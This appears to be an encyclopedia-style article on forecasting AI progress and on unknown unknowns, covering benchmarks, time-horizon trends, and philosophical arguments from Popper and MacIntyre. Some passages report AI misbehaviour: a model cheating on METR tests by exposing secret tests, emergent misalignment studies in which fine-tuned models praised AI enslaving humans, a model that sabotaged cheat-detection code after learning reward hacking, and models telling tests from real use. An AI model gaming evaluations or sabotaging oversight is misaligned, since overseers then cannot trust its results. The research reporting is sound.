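# Unknown unknowns in the future course of AI: how far progress beyond today's language models can be predicted

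## How AI progress is forecast from trends

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will reach a given level of ability. The level that draws most attention is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter a good deal. Most forecasts rely on extrapolation, which means measuring a trend, such as in computing power or test scores, and extending it.

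Extrapolation assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will continue. It does not account for unknown unknowns, which are possibilities that a forecaster has not thought of and so has not assigned their own probabilities. How much this matters depends on what the trend lines measure and what a forecaster must assume to get from them to a date for AGI.

### Making a language model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which take in text and produce text, code or commands to other software. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours and last updated in October 2026, explains in plain terms how developers build them.

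In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds text from the internet to a neural network, a mathematical structure with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network predicts the next piece of text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions, the result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but often produces nonsense.

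Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to do more of whatever earned a reward. At first, human raters picked the most helpful answers. The most important form now uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the final answer is right, training makes that sort of reasoning more likely. This did not seem to work before 2023, because single steps were too unreliable for a long chain to reach a useful result, but it worked in 2024. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and outsiders mostly cannot. OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model trained this way, got 70%.

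A third source of ability is extra computation when the model answers. It can reason for longer, or attempt a problem a thousand times and return the most common answer. Developers also build agents by surrounding the model with software that gives it memory and tools, so that it can plan, act, look at the results and revise the plan. The main training methods have stayed in use. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra* still credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend).

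### What the trend lines measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is useful for comparing models only while they get some of the tasks right and some wrong. Once they get nearly everything right, the benchmark is "saturated". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that test questions from widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data.

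A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computation spent on training. A common form is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the error, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate. E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Ten times as many parameters shrink the middle term by a fixed factor, so each further gain in accuracy costs a multiple of the last. The word "law" is generous, since the formula only describes a regularity in the data, and L is an error in predicting text, which is some distance from the ability to do a job.

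METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, devised a measure closer to work. Its researchers introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025): the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes. In simplified form the curve is

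p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the model's horizon and β the steepness of the decline (a different β from the one above). When t equals h, p is one half. A twelve-hour horizon therefore refers to the human's working time; the model may need far less.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took the values from METR's data file in October. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If horizons double every four months, which 80,000 Hours gives as the recent pace, going from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about 14 months.

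Newer models have time horizons of more than 16 hours, beyond the range of the original tasks. In November, METR responded with a revision by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

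The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. It fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating a model's general capability to its expected score. It uses the overlapping results of many models to infer both how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166. Lee also shows that a single score can hide differences between subjects, since Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167.

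Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point increase should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of "better", the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of "hotter", and that talk of exponential progress or of hitting a wall therefore lacks a foundation. This objection is strong against claims about the shape of progress, including Epoch AI's finding that its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024. It applies less to concrete questions, such as when a model will complete tasks that take a person a month.

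### The standard forecast as a chain

The usual trend-based forecast joins four claims:

1. Inputs, chiefly computation and research effort, grow at a rate one can measure.
2. Scores rise as inputs grow.
3. Scores stand for the ability to do useful work.
4. Useful ability above some level counts as AGI.

80,000 Hours gives a typical example. As of September 2026, the best models could complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is nearly six doublings away. If task length doubles every four months, models would reach month-long tasks in the second half of 2028, or in early 2030 at the pre-2024 rate of one doubling every seven months. 80,000 Hours thinks a model at that level might be close to a human machine-learning engineer in productivity, and that companies could run millions of copies.

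The growth of inputs is the best-documented trend. Training computation has risen more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year, so "effective compute" has grown roughly twelvefold a year. 80,000 Hours expects the computation available for training to at least triple annually until 2028 and then meet physical limits. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes all the leading ones, so their production cannot grow much longer by displacing phone chips. New factories need lithography machines from a single supplier, ASML, whose output might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, computation would then grow by about 50% a year. Forecasters have also considered that a war over Taiwan or a regulatory crackdown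 could stop the growth sooner.

It is harder to assume that scores will keep rising with inputs, because the main source of improvement has already changed once. Pretraining drove most of the gains from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When its growth slowed, reinforcement learning took over, but that has now used up its easy growth too. It was a tiny fraction of training computation in 2024 and is now the majority, so it can grow only as fast as the total. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver of progress every one or two years and expects at least one more by 2030. That may be right, but anyone who extends the trend is relying on inventions that do not yet exist.

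Scores can also stop measuring what they used to. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, for example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. Ordinary revisions have affected the estimates less. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, though it could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer public.

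### From scores to useful work

The sharpest disagreement is over whether benchmark scores reflect useful ability. Forecasts rely heavily on the time horizon, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But tasks that a program can mark are tidier than most jobs.

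Recent tests support this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its November revision, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Both results measure ability today, so a forecaster can accept them and still expect models to close the gap on schedule, provided that they improve as fast at messy work as at tidy work.

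Ramez Naam, a technology writer, denies that METR's trend carries over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. Naam finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. But four months is a short period, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic. Staff may also give harder work to better models, which would make progress look slower than it is. In support of the trend, 80,000 Hours cites METR's finding that performance on the messier tasks in its suite improved at similar rates. It adds that revenue from frontier AI has more than tripled each year since 2022, which is hard to explain if the models are good only at tests. That revenue shows that the models are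 useful, but not that they can take on month-long projects. The question seems open, and evidence like Naam's over a longer period would settle it.

Usefulness could lag behind scores and then catch up abruptly, because errors compound over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a twenty-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. A modest gain in reliability can turn a useless assistant into a useful one, so a lack of growth in real-world use is weak evidence that the next model will be no better.

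### Other methods, and the spread of dates

Forecasters also use methods other than extending trends. Some survey large numbers of AI researchers about when AI will reach certain milestones and report the median date. Others use forecasting panels and prediction markets, which collect probabilities from people who revise them as news arrives. Forecasters also use models of research automation to estimate how much AI will speed up AI research and how that will affect the timing of later advances. Written scenarios describe one possible course of events in detail, and the best known is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. These methods and trend extension share much of their evidence, since survey respondents and scenario writers have usually seen the same charts.

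Their answers lie decades apart:

| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, as 80,000 Hours reported it in October 2026 | AI beats human experts at almost all cognitive tasks | One to three years after an "automated coder", itself due around 2027–2030 |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026, absent a major pause | AI can cause transformative effects | About 40% within the next few years; a further 30% before 2036 |
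| Prediction markets and computation-based models, in Sarma and colleagues, early 2026 | AGI, under several definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Survey of AI researchers, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The 80,000 Hours author says his percentages can move by 25 points depending on the day. The survey was the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, but its answers date from 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had taken off. Its median of 2047 was already 13 years earlier than the median from the previous year's survey.

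Some of the spread comes from differences in definitions and in how questions are asked. The last two rows come from one survey and differ by 69 years, mainly because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as researchers to build them. Even when the definition stays the same, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

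## What counts as an unknown unknown

A known unknown is a question that a forecaster has asked but cannot answer with confidence. The date of AGI is an example, because even forecasters whose answers differ by decades have all asked when it will arrive. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the forecaster has not considered at all. If a forecaster gives an event a one-in-a-thousand chance and it happens, the event is a surprise but not an unknown unknown, because the forecaster had considered it.

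Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a press briefing on 12 February 2002, though people in the American weapons industry had used it since the 1960s. A reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know" (CNN, 2002). His reply did not fit the question, because the reporter had just named the possibility, which made it a known unknown at most for everyone in the room. Another reporter asked whether this was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld would not say.

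### Neighbouring ideas

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Knight reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as a fire insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped this way. The arrival of AGI is uncertain in this sense, since there are no earlier arrivals to count. But Knight's typical businessman has an opinion about what a venture may earn, and more or less confidence in it, so he already has the possibilities in mind. Knight mentions only in passing a further factor, events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. This comes close to an unknown unknown, although "by any one" adds the stricter condition that nobody expected the event.

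Knight also conceded that in a single decision it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, because a person turns an opinion into odds either way. This supports people who put percentages on AGI dates, but it doesn't help them with events they have no opinion about.

"Deep uncertainty" comes from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

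1. the models that relate the main forces shaping the future
2. the probabilities of the important variables in those models
3. the value of the possible outcomes

The dispute over whether METR's time horizons carry over to real work is an example of deep uncertainty. People facing deep uncertainty usually know it because they can see that they disagree. Unknown unknowns don't show up as disagreement. Forecasters could agree on the model, the probabilities and the values, and still all be wrong because of an event none of them had considered. Lempert and colleagues connect the two ideas by warning that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future.

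Model uncertainty is narrower. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, divides a statistical model into a structure S, such as the shape of a curve, and parameters, the numbers that fix the curve once its shape is settled. Doubling every four months or every seven is a question about a parameter of the time-horizon trend. Whether the trend is exponential at all is a question about structure. For a finite list of structures, Draper's recommended forecast comes to

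p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, S) · p(S | x)

where x is what the forecaster knows, y is what the forecaster wants to predict, and the sum runs over the structures on the list. Each structure yields its own forecast, and each forecast counts in proportion to how probable the structure is. Analysts commonly pick the structure that fits best and proceed as if it were certain, which sets one p(S | x) to 1 and the rest to 0. Their error bars then tend to come out too narrow.

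Analysts can't fix this by listing every possible structure. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 sequences, so a fully general model of them has 1,023 free numbers. The usual assumption, that the observations behave like tosses of one biased coin, reduces that to one. Draper concludes that analysts must always give zero probability to most possible structures. Some of those zeros are deliberate, but others belong to structures the analyst never wrote down, and in those cases model uncertainty begins to overlap with unknown unknowns.

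Some uncertainty would remain however much anyone learned. Baker's *Aleatoric uncertainty* gives the coin flip as an example. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) offer engineers a more modest definition, under which an uncertainty is aleatory if the modeller foresees no way of reducing it. A coin flip is unpredictable even though everyone knows both possible outcomes. An unknown unknown is a possibility that people have not considered but that someone better informed could tell them about in one sentence.

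Much of the uncertainty about AI seems to come from gaps in knowledge that someone could fill, rather than from chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts AI with sport, where leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results unpredictable. It suggests that a question such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might involve almost no chance, because someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know whether scaling laws will hold and whether cheap AI labour will replace human workers or complement them. That probably goes too far for a date 24 years away, since wars, elections and accidents can change what companies can build.

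The black swan is the concept most easily confused with the unknown unknown. *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) gives it three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, its impact is extreme, and afterwards people construct explanations that make it look predictable. An unknown unknown needs neither a large impact nor a later explanation, and most are surely trivial. Some black swans are also not unknown unknowns, because forecasters had already considered them. The notes to a later edition of the prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, also count the failure of a highly expected event as a black swan, and a forecaster who gives an event a 95% probability has given its failure 5%.

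### For whom, and when

*On the Plumage of Birds* rejects the idea of an "objective Black Swan" that is the same for all observers. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, were a black swan for the victims but not for the perpetrators. Unknown unknowns also depend on the observer, and they change over time, because a possibility stops being an unknown unknown for a person who hears of it. People therefore cannot give an example of their own current unknown unknowns, since they can only describe possibilities they have already thought of.

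An event is an unknown unknown for a whole field only if nobody in the field had thought of it. That is hard to establish, because people do not publish every idea and a single old blog post can disprove it. Usually the evidence can show at most that hardly anyone had thought of the event.

Whether an event counts as an unknown unknown also depends on how broadly one describes it. 80,000 Hours' list for the years to 2030 includes "Developers will find a new source of progress", and a forecaster can give that a probability without any idea what the source will be. But every event is new if one describes it in enough detail. A sensible rule is to use the broadest description that would have changed the forecast if the forecaster had thought of it.

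A forecaster's model can also leave out possibilities that the forecaster has considered. For example, an extended trend line doesn't account for a war over Taiwan, although many people who extend such lines have considered one. For those people, such a war would be a known unknown.

### Date, method, order and effects

A forecaster can foresee one aspect of an event and miss another. In AI it helps to separate four objects of prediction:

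- the date at which systems reach a given level of ability
- the method that gets them there
- the order in which abilities arrive
- the effects, both on how the systems behave and on the world

Forecasters extend trends to predict when AI will reach a given level of performance. They can get the date right without knowing which methods will produce the gains, as when scores kept rising while the main source of gains moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The range of possible speeds is also well documented. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or plateaus, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically, so none of these outcomes is an unknown unknown to someone who has read the report.

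The order in which abilities will arrive is harder to predict from a trend, because a single score averages over abilities that arrive at different times. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. A forecaster could have predicted the average score exactly and still have expected systems to count objects reliably before they could answer expert-level questions.

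The effects of an ability can surprise people even after the ability has arrived. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Someone could have correctly predicted that models would reason better without considering how this would affect the tests.

### The olympiad gold medal

In 2025 leading AI systems reached a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main mathematics contest for secondary-school students. This was a known unknown for the forecasters who had asked years earlier whether AI would do it by a set date, even though several of them had given it a low probability.

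It is hard to say whether the forecasters gave the medal too low a probability, because events with a 10% chance still happen about one time in ten. If one forecaster had said 10% and another 50%, the medal would make the second forecaster's estimate five times as credible, relative to the first's, as it was before. That is meaningful evidence, but it takes many questions to show that someone's probabilities are systematically too low.

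How AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad may have surprised people more than when it did. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard with a system that needed people to translate the problems into a formal language for checking proofs. A year later its gold-medal model, a version of the general-purpose Gemini, worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. A forecaster could have expected a gold medal in 2025 but from a very different kind of system.

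### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, showed how much a language model could gain by reasoning at length before it answers. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American math olympiad with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning.

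Neither ingredient was new. Chess programs had long played better when given more time to search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that in the game of Hex, ten times as much computation in training could replace about fifteen times as much during play. The same year, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a language model write 100 solutions to each problem and a second model pick the best. This improved results about as much as they would have expected from making the model 30 times as large.

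Work on written reasoning followed quickly. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57% when it was given eight worked examples with the steps spelled out. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) then trained a model on its own reasoning. The model attempted many problems, the researchers trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers, and they repeated the cycle. This method is recognisably a forerunner of the training that 80,000 Hours describes for today's models. In August 2024, a month before o1's release, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues) reported that on some problems a small model with extra computation at answer time could beat one 14 times its size.

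The method behind reasoning models was already in print, and some people expected a great deal from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024 that models able to think for the equivalent of months would be a large step forward. Most forecasters lacked a good estimate of how well the method would work and how soon. For anyone who had followed these papers, reasoning models were a known unknown, and they misjudged how large the effect would be. Reasoning models may well have been an unknown unknown for a forecaster who only watched pretraining curves, though a week of reading the published research would have changed that.

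### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics, violence or the relation of humans to machines. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what its developers intended. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

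The researchers picked the eight questions because they brought out the behaviour, so the 20% overstates how common it was. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the behaviour, and models trained on the same flawed code almost never did when the user had asked for it for a security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not produce the effect, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

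Other groups soon found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also produced it with reinforcement learning. They traced it to an internal pattern of activity associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary development. They gave a model information about ways to cheat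 on programming tasks and trained it on real tasks that allowed such cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating.

Perhaps nobody had anticipated this result. Researchers knew by 2023 that further training could weaken a model's refusals, but a model that stops refusing harmful requests does not necessarily volunteer hostility when someone asks for its wishes. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, came closer. It suggested that a model trained to play a good character might flip into the opposite one, but it did not predict that flawed code would cause the flip. Betley's team found the result by accident while studying something else. Before publication, they showed other researchers a long list of possible findings that included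 the real ones, which the respondents rated as highly surprising. This suggests that the result was unexpected, but the evidence is imperfect because the list gave respondents the idea, so their ratings cannot show whether they would have thought of it themselves.

Of these cases, only emergent misalignment was an unknown unknown for nearly everyone in the field, until early 2025. It is an effect of training that no date or benchmark score would have revealed. Since then it has been a known unknown, because researchers now ask in advance whether a given kind of training will cause it.

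### Surprise and miscalibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen, about half of those they give a 50% chance happen, and so on. They are miscalibrated if the frequencies differ systematically from the chances they gave. Many apparent unknown unknowns are possibilities that forecasters had listed and then neglected.

Draper gives an example from outside AI. In 1980 a working group of 43 economists and energy experts at Stanford used ten economic models and twelve scenarios to forecast world oil prices. In the scenario they chose as a plausible middle case, the models' average for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with implied 90% limits of $27 and $51. The group wrote in its summary that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, although it warned readers not to treat the middle case as a forecast. The actual price in 1986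 was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies had invested some $500 billion based on forecasts like these.

One of the group's other eleven scenarios resembled the collapse, so something like it could be foreseen. Anyone who relied only on the middle case in effect gave that scenario a probability of zero. AI forecasters can make the same mistake when they mention that the method might change, or that answer-time computation might prove useful, and then publish a range of dates based only on the present trend.

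The distinction matters because forecasters can correct miscalibration, but not unknown unknowns, by recording their probabilities, comparing them with what happens and giving more weight to the scenarios they had set aside. They have no recorded probability for an unknown unknown, so this procedure cannot detect it. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on every question posed about AI without having thought to ask whether training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis.

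## The argument that future inventions cannot be foreseen

Forecasters can turn some unknown unknowns into known unknowns by reading more widely, as the papers that came before reasoning models show. But several philosophers have argued that reading can only help so much, because nobody can know a discovery before someone makes it. If they are right and the future of AI depends on discoveries, part of it would be unpredictable even to the best-read forecaster.

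### Popper's argument

Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, gave the best-known version in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that people can use to predict its course, as Marx thought he could predict the fall of capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out Popper's own summary, which has two premises and a main conclusion:

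1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper concluded from this that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough illustrates the reasoning with Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited food. He could not account for what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

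The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper thought it almost self-evident, since anyone who knew today what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have made the discovery. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Roughly, the predictor cannot finish predicting a result before it reaches the result itself, so the prediction comes too late. But the proof does not rule out a better-informed outsider predicting what others will find. Researchers inside an AI company, for example, may know about a result months before public forecasters do.

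Popper accepted conditional predictions about society, which state that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. By this standard, "the error will fall by this much if a developer uses ten times the computation" is an ordinary scientific prediction. "AGI will arrive by 2030" is closer to what Popper called prophecy, because it also assumes that the necessary conditions will hold.

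### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is hard to doubt in AI, where new methods have produced much of the progress. But the premise is only that knowledge strongly influences history, and some features of the future may not depend on what anyone discovers. McDonough gives the example of a woman who learns in therapy why she ruins her relationships, and then ruins the next one. He uses it to defend Oswald Spengler's intuitive prophecies about the decline of cultures, but the example is weak support for them. Still, Popper's premises seem to show at most that nobody can predict everything important about the future, which leaves room for predicting some of it.

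Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes a similar point and adds an objection to the second premise. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, it is true by definition that nobody has it yet, but this does not show that there will be any such knowledge. By the same reasoning, a teacher could tell a class that they will get some questions wrong because nobody knows the answers they don't know. The historical record does support Popper, since people have constantly learned things that nobody anticipated. So his argument, at least in its informal version, rests not on strict logic but on experience, much as trend forecasts do.

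Alasdair MacIntyre tried to say which discoveries the argument covers. In *After Virtue* (1981), he borrows an example from Popper in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and so invents it. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3* lists this kind of invention among MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability, which also include decisions people have not yet made and their attempts to outguess one another.

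MacIntyre limits the claim to "radically new" concepts. A flying machine does not qualify, because anyone who knew about birds and machines could combine the two ideas. "A machine that does most intellectual work" also combines familiar ideas, so the wheel argument does not rule out predicting it. The argument applies to methods that need a concept nobody has formed, and it is unclear how many AI inventions are of this kind. Reasoning models, for example, combined methods that researchers already knew.

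MacIntyre also argues from mathematical logic. Alonzo Church proved that in any system rich enough for arithmetic, no mechanical procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no program could identify even some of the theorems that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because Church's result rules out only a procedure that works for every statement. A program can still search through all proofs up to a given length, and a forecaster can give odds on a conjecture without proving or disproving it.

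### Ideas that scientists overlooked

The philosopher Kyle Stanford supplies some of the historical evidence needed to support Popper's argument. Scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces this worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

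Stanford (2006), in *Exceeding Our Grasp*, draws his cases from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin, for instance, supposed that particles from all over a parent's body gathered in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both had developed from the same inherited material. In a review of the book, Votsis summarises Stanford's general claim that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that were about as well supported by the evidence of the day as the theories they held.

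Forecasters reason the same way when they argue that AGI will not arrive by some date because they can think of no method that would produce it by then. Stanford's cases are a reason to give less weight to that argument, and equally to the argument that progress will continue because nobody can think of an obstacle.

Stanford's opponents reply that much of an old theory often survives in its replacement. Breeders' rules of thumb about heredity, for example, outlived several explanations of why they worked. A regularity can therefore outlast people's understanding of its causes, as trend forecasts require.

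### Predicting the rate without the invention

Forecasters can predict that people will make discoveries, and how fast, without predicting what those discoveries will be. Even MacIntyre accepts that researchers can explain how often discoveries occur in a given period.

Moore's law is probably the clearest example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he lowered the pace to one doubling every two years. As a formula,

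N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

where N₀ is the number of components at the start, t the years since then and T the doubling time. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. Getting from 2,300 to 104 billion takes about 25 doublings, or one every 2.1 years, so the pace Moore gave in 1975 was about right for half a century.

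The industry needed many inventions to keep up with Moore's forecasts, but he did not have to know what they would be to make the forecasts. Engineers changed the material that insulates the transistor's gate, raised the channel into an upright fin and learned to print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. For years, targets that no known manufacturing method could meet were marked in red on the industry's roadmap, and companies still planned to meet them.

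Popper's answer to forecasts like this was to distinguish scientific laws, which hold universally, from trends, which can stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change. Clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs each second, is an example of a trend. It rose from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and then nearly stopped rising, mainly because faster chips ran too hot. The fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 gigahertz, whereas the old pace would have taken them to several hundred. Someone who had seen only the curves for clock speed and transistor counts in 2004 would have had trouble telling which would continue. Moore's law is also not representative of technological trends, because it is famous for having lasted and companies treated it as a target.

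Popper and MacIntyre give good reason to think that nobody can describe a radically new method in advance, but they do not show that forecasters cannot estimate how often new methods will arrive or how much they will improve performance. Transistor counts grew smoothly as new inventions arrived, and whether AI trends do the same has to be checked against data.

80,000 Hours, for example, expects at least one new source of progress by 2030. If new sources arrive at random, at an average of λ a year, the chance that none arrives in t years is e^(−λt). The chance of none in four years is then about 14% if the average is one every two years, and about 2% if it is one a year. But these figures assume a constant rate, and the evidence for that rate is a handful of past changes.

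### Whether inventors see it coming

Even a well-measured rate of progress is not enough to predict when a particular invention will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect a clear signal that AGI is near. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to react, and that there is no equivalent for AGI.

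He then claims that five years before an important technology appears, it very often still seems decades away, even to scientists at the centre of the work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one.

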